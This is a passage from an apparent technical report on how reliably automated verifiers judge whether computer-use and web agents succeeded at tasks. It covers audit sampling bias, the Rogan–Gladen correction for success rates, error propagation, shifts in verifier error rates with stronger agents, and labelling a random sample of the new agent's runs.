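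This is good evidence that some labels are wrong, but weaker evidence of how many. Both reviewers were models and saw only the agent's log and up to ten screenshots, so they could not open a file to settle a dispute. The audit also covered only the runs on which VeriCUA and the label disagreed, so it could not find wrong labels that VeriCUA agreed with. Correcting labels only where a verifier disagrees with them can never lower that verifier's score. Cui and colleagues avoided this problem when they relabelled OSWorld-Verified by reviewing both the runs that the scripts had passed and those they had failed.

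Audits of accepted runs have a similar limitation, because they cannot show how many good runs the verifier rejected. Wei, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ANCHOR*, used a verifier to select training runs for desktop agents. People then judged 100 runs sampled after this filter, apparently all accepted by the verifier, and agreed that 87 were successes. Wei and colleagues report this as an accuracy of 87% (95% confidence interval 79% to 92%), but it is the verifier's precision. A fair audit also needs a sample of rejected runs.

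### Correcting a measured success rate

Developers often use a verifier to estimate how often an agent succeeds. The share of claims that the verifier accepts is a biased estimate because it includes some false claims and leaves out some true ones. If a share *p* of the claims are true, the accepted share is

*m* = *p*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *p*)*a*.

Solving for *p* gives

*p* = (*m* − *a*) / (1 − *a* − *b*).

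If the example verifier accepts 52% of claims, the estimate is (0.52 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10 − 0.20) = 60%. Epidemiologists use the same formula, called the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to estimate how common a disease is when the test for it is imperfect.

The result is only as good as the estimates of *a* and *b*. If *b* is really 0.15, the success rate is 56%, and if it is 0.25, the success rate is 65%. When the verifier has checked *N* runs, the standard error of *p* (SE, its typical sampling error) is approximately

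√[ *m*(1 − *m*)/*N* + *p*² SE(*b*)² + (1 − *p*)² SE(*a*)² ] / (1 − *a* − *b*).

Suppose the developers measured *b* on 100 true claims and *a* on 100 false ones, and the verifier then checked 1,000 new claims. The standard errors of *b* and *a* are 0.04 and 0.03, and the 95% interval for the success rate is about 51% to 69%. If *a* and *b* were known exactly, it would be 56% to 64%. Checking a million more claims would narrow the first interval only to about 52% to 68%, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 200 claims used to measure *a* and *b*.

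Dividing by 1 − *a* − *b* also magnifies every error, and more so when the verifier is weak. It multiplies errors in the accepted share by about 1.4 for the example verifier and by more than three for WebVoyager's original judge, whose error rates on Rosset and colleagues' first set were 0.45 and 0.24.

### When the agent changes

The formula assumes that *a* and *b* are the same for the new runs as for the labelled ones. A stronger agent may break this assumption because it solves the easy tasks, and its remaining failures can be harder to detect. It may also complete tasks more cleanly, which would make its successes easier to recognise. That would fit the data from Cui and colleagues, whose verifier had a lower false rejection rate on the stronger agent.

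Rosset and colleagues tested how well the judges that come with three benchmarks assess two agents, Fara-7B and a stronger one built on GPT-5. They used the Universal Verifier's verdicts as the reference labels.

| Benchmark | Judge's *a*, Fara-7B | Judge's *a*, GPT-5 agent |
|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | 60% | 72% |
| Online-Mind2Web | 23% | 49% |
| WebTailBench | 25% | 49% |

All three judges appear to accept more of the stronger agent's failures, but the table probably overstates this effect. Some of these "failures" are probably good runs that the Universal Verifier wrongly rejected. A stronger agent has more good runs that can be wrongly rejected, so *a* would seem to rise even if the judges had not changed.

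Correcting an acceptance rate with error rates measured on a different agent can give an impossible result. The Universal Verifier accepted 71% of the GPT-5 agent's runs on WebVoyager. With the rates measured on Fara-7B in the first set, *a* = 0.01 and *b* = 0.32, the formula gives (0.71 − 0.01) / 0.67 = 104%. Either the estimate of *b* was too high by chance, or the verifier makes fewer false rejections on this agent and these tasks. A smaller error would be harder to notice because the result would look plausible.

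Comparisons between agents can go wrong in the same way. If *a* and *b* are the same for two agents and add up to less than 1, the agent with the higher accepted share also has the higher success rate, apart from chance, so the formula would never change their order. On WebArena, the GPT-4o judge ranked Qwen2.5-VL above GPT-4o, while the experts ranked it well below. Applying one such pair of error rates to both agents therefore could not reproduce the experts' order.

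It is safer to label some of the new agent's own runs. Suppose people review 100 accepted and 100 rejected claims, chosen at random, and find that 92% of the acceptances were right and 25% of the rejections were wrong. If the verifier accepted 52% of all claims, the success rate is

0.52 × 0.92 + 0.48 × 0.25 = 60%.

With 1,000 claims, the 95% interval runs from about 55% to 65%. This is narrower than the interval from the correction formula, although both methods use 200 labels, and this method does not assume that old error rates still hold. Prediction-powered inference, a more recent method, works on a similar principle. It takes the share of all runs that the verifier accepted and adds the average difference between label and verdict in a random labelled sample. In this example, false rejections are 12% of all claims and false acceptances 4%, so it would add 8 points to the accepted share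 of 52%.

Both methods still depend on the reviewers' accuracy. If reviewers pass one in ten failed runs and never reject a successful one, an agent that succeeds on 60% of runs will appear to succeed on 64%, no matter how many runs they label.
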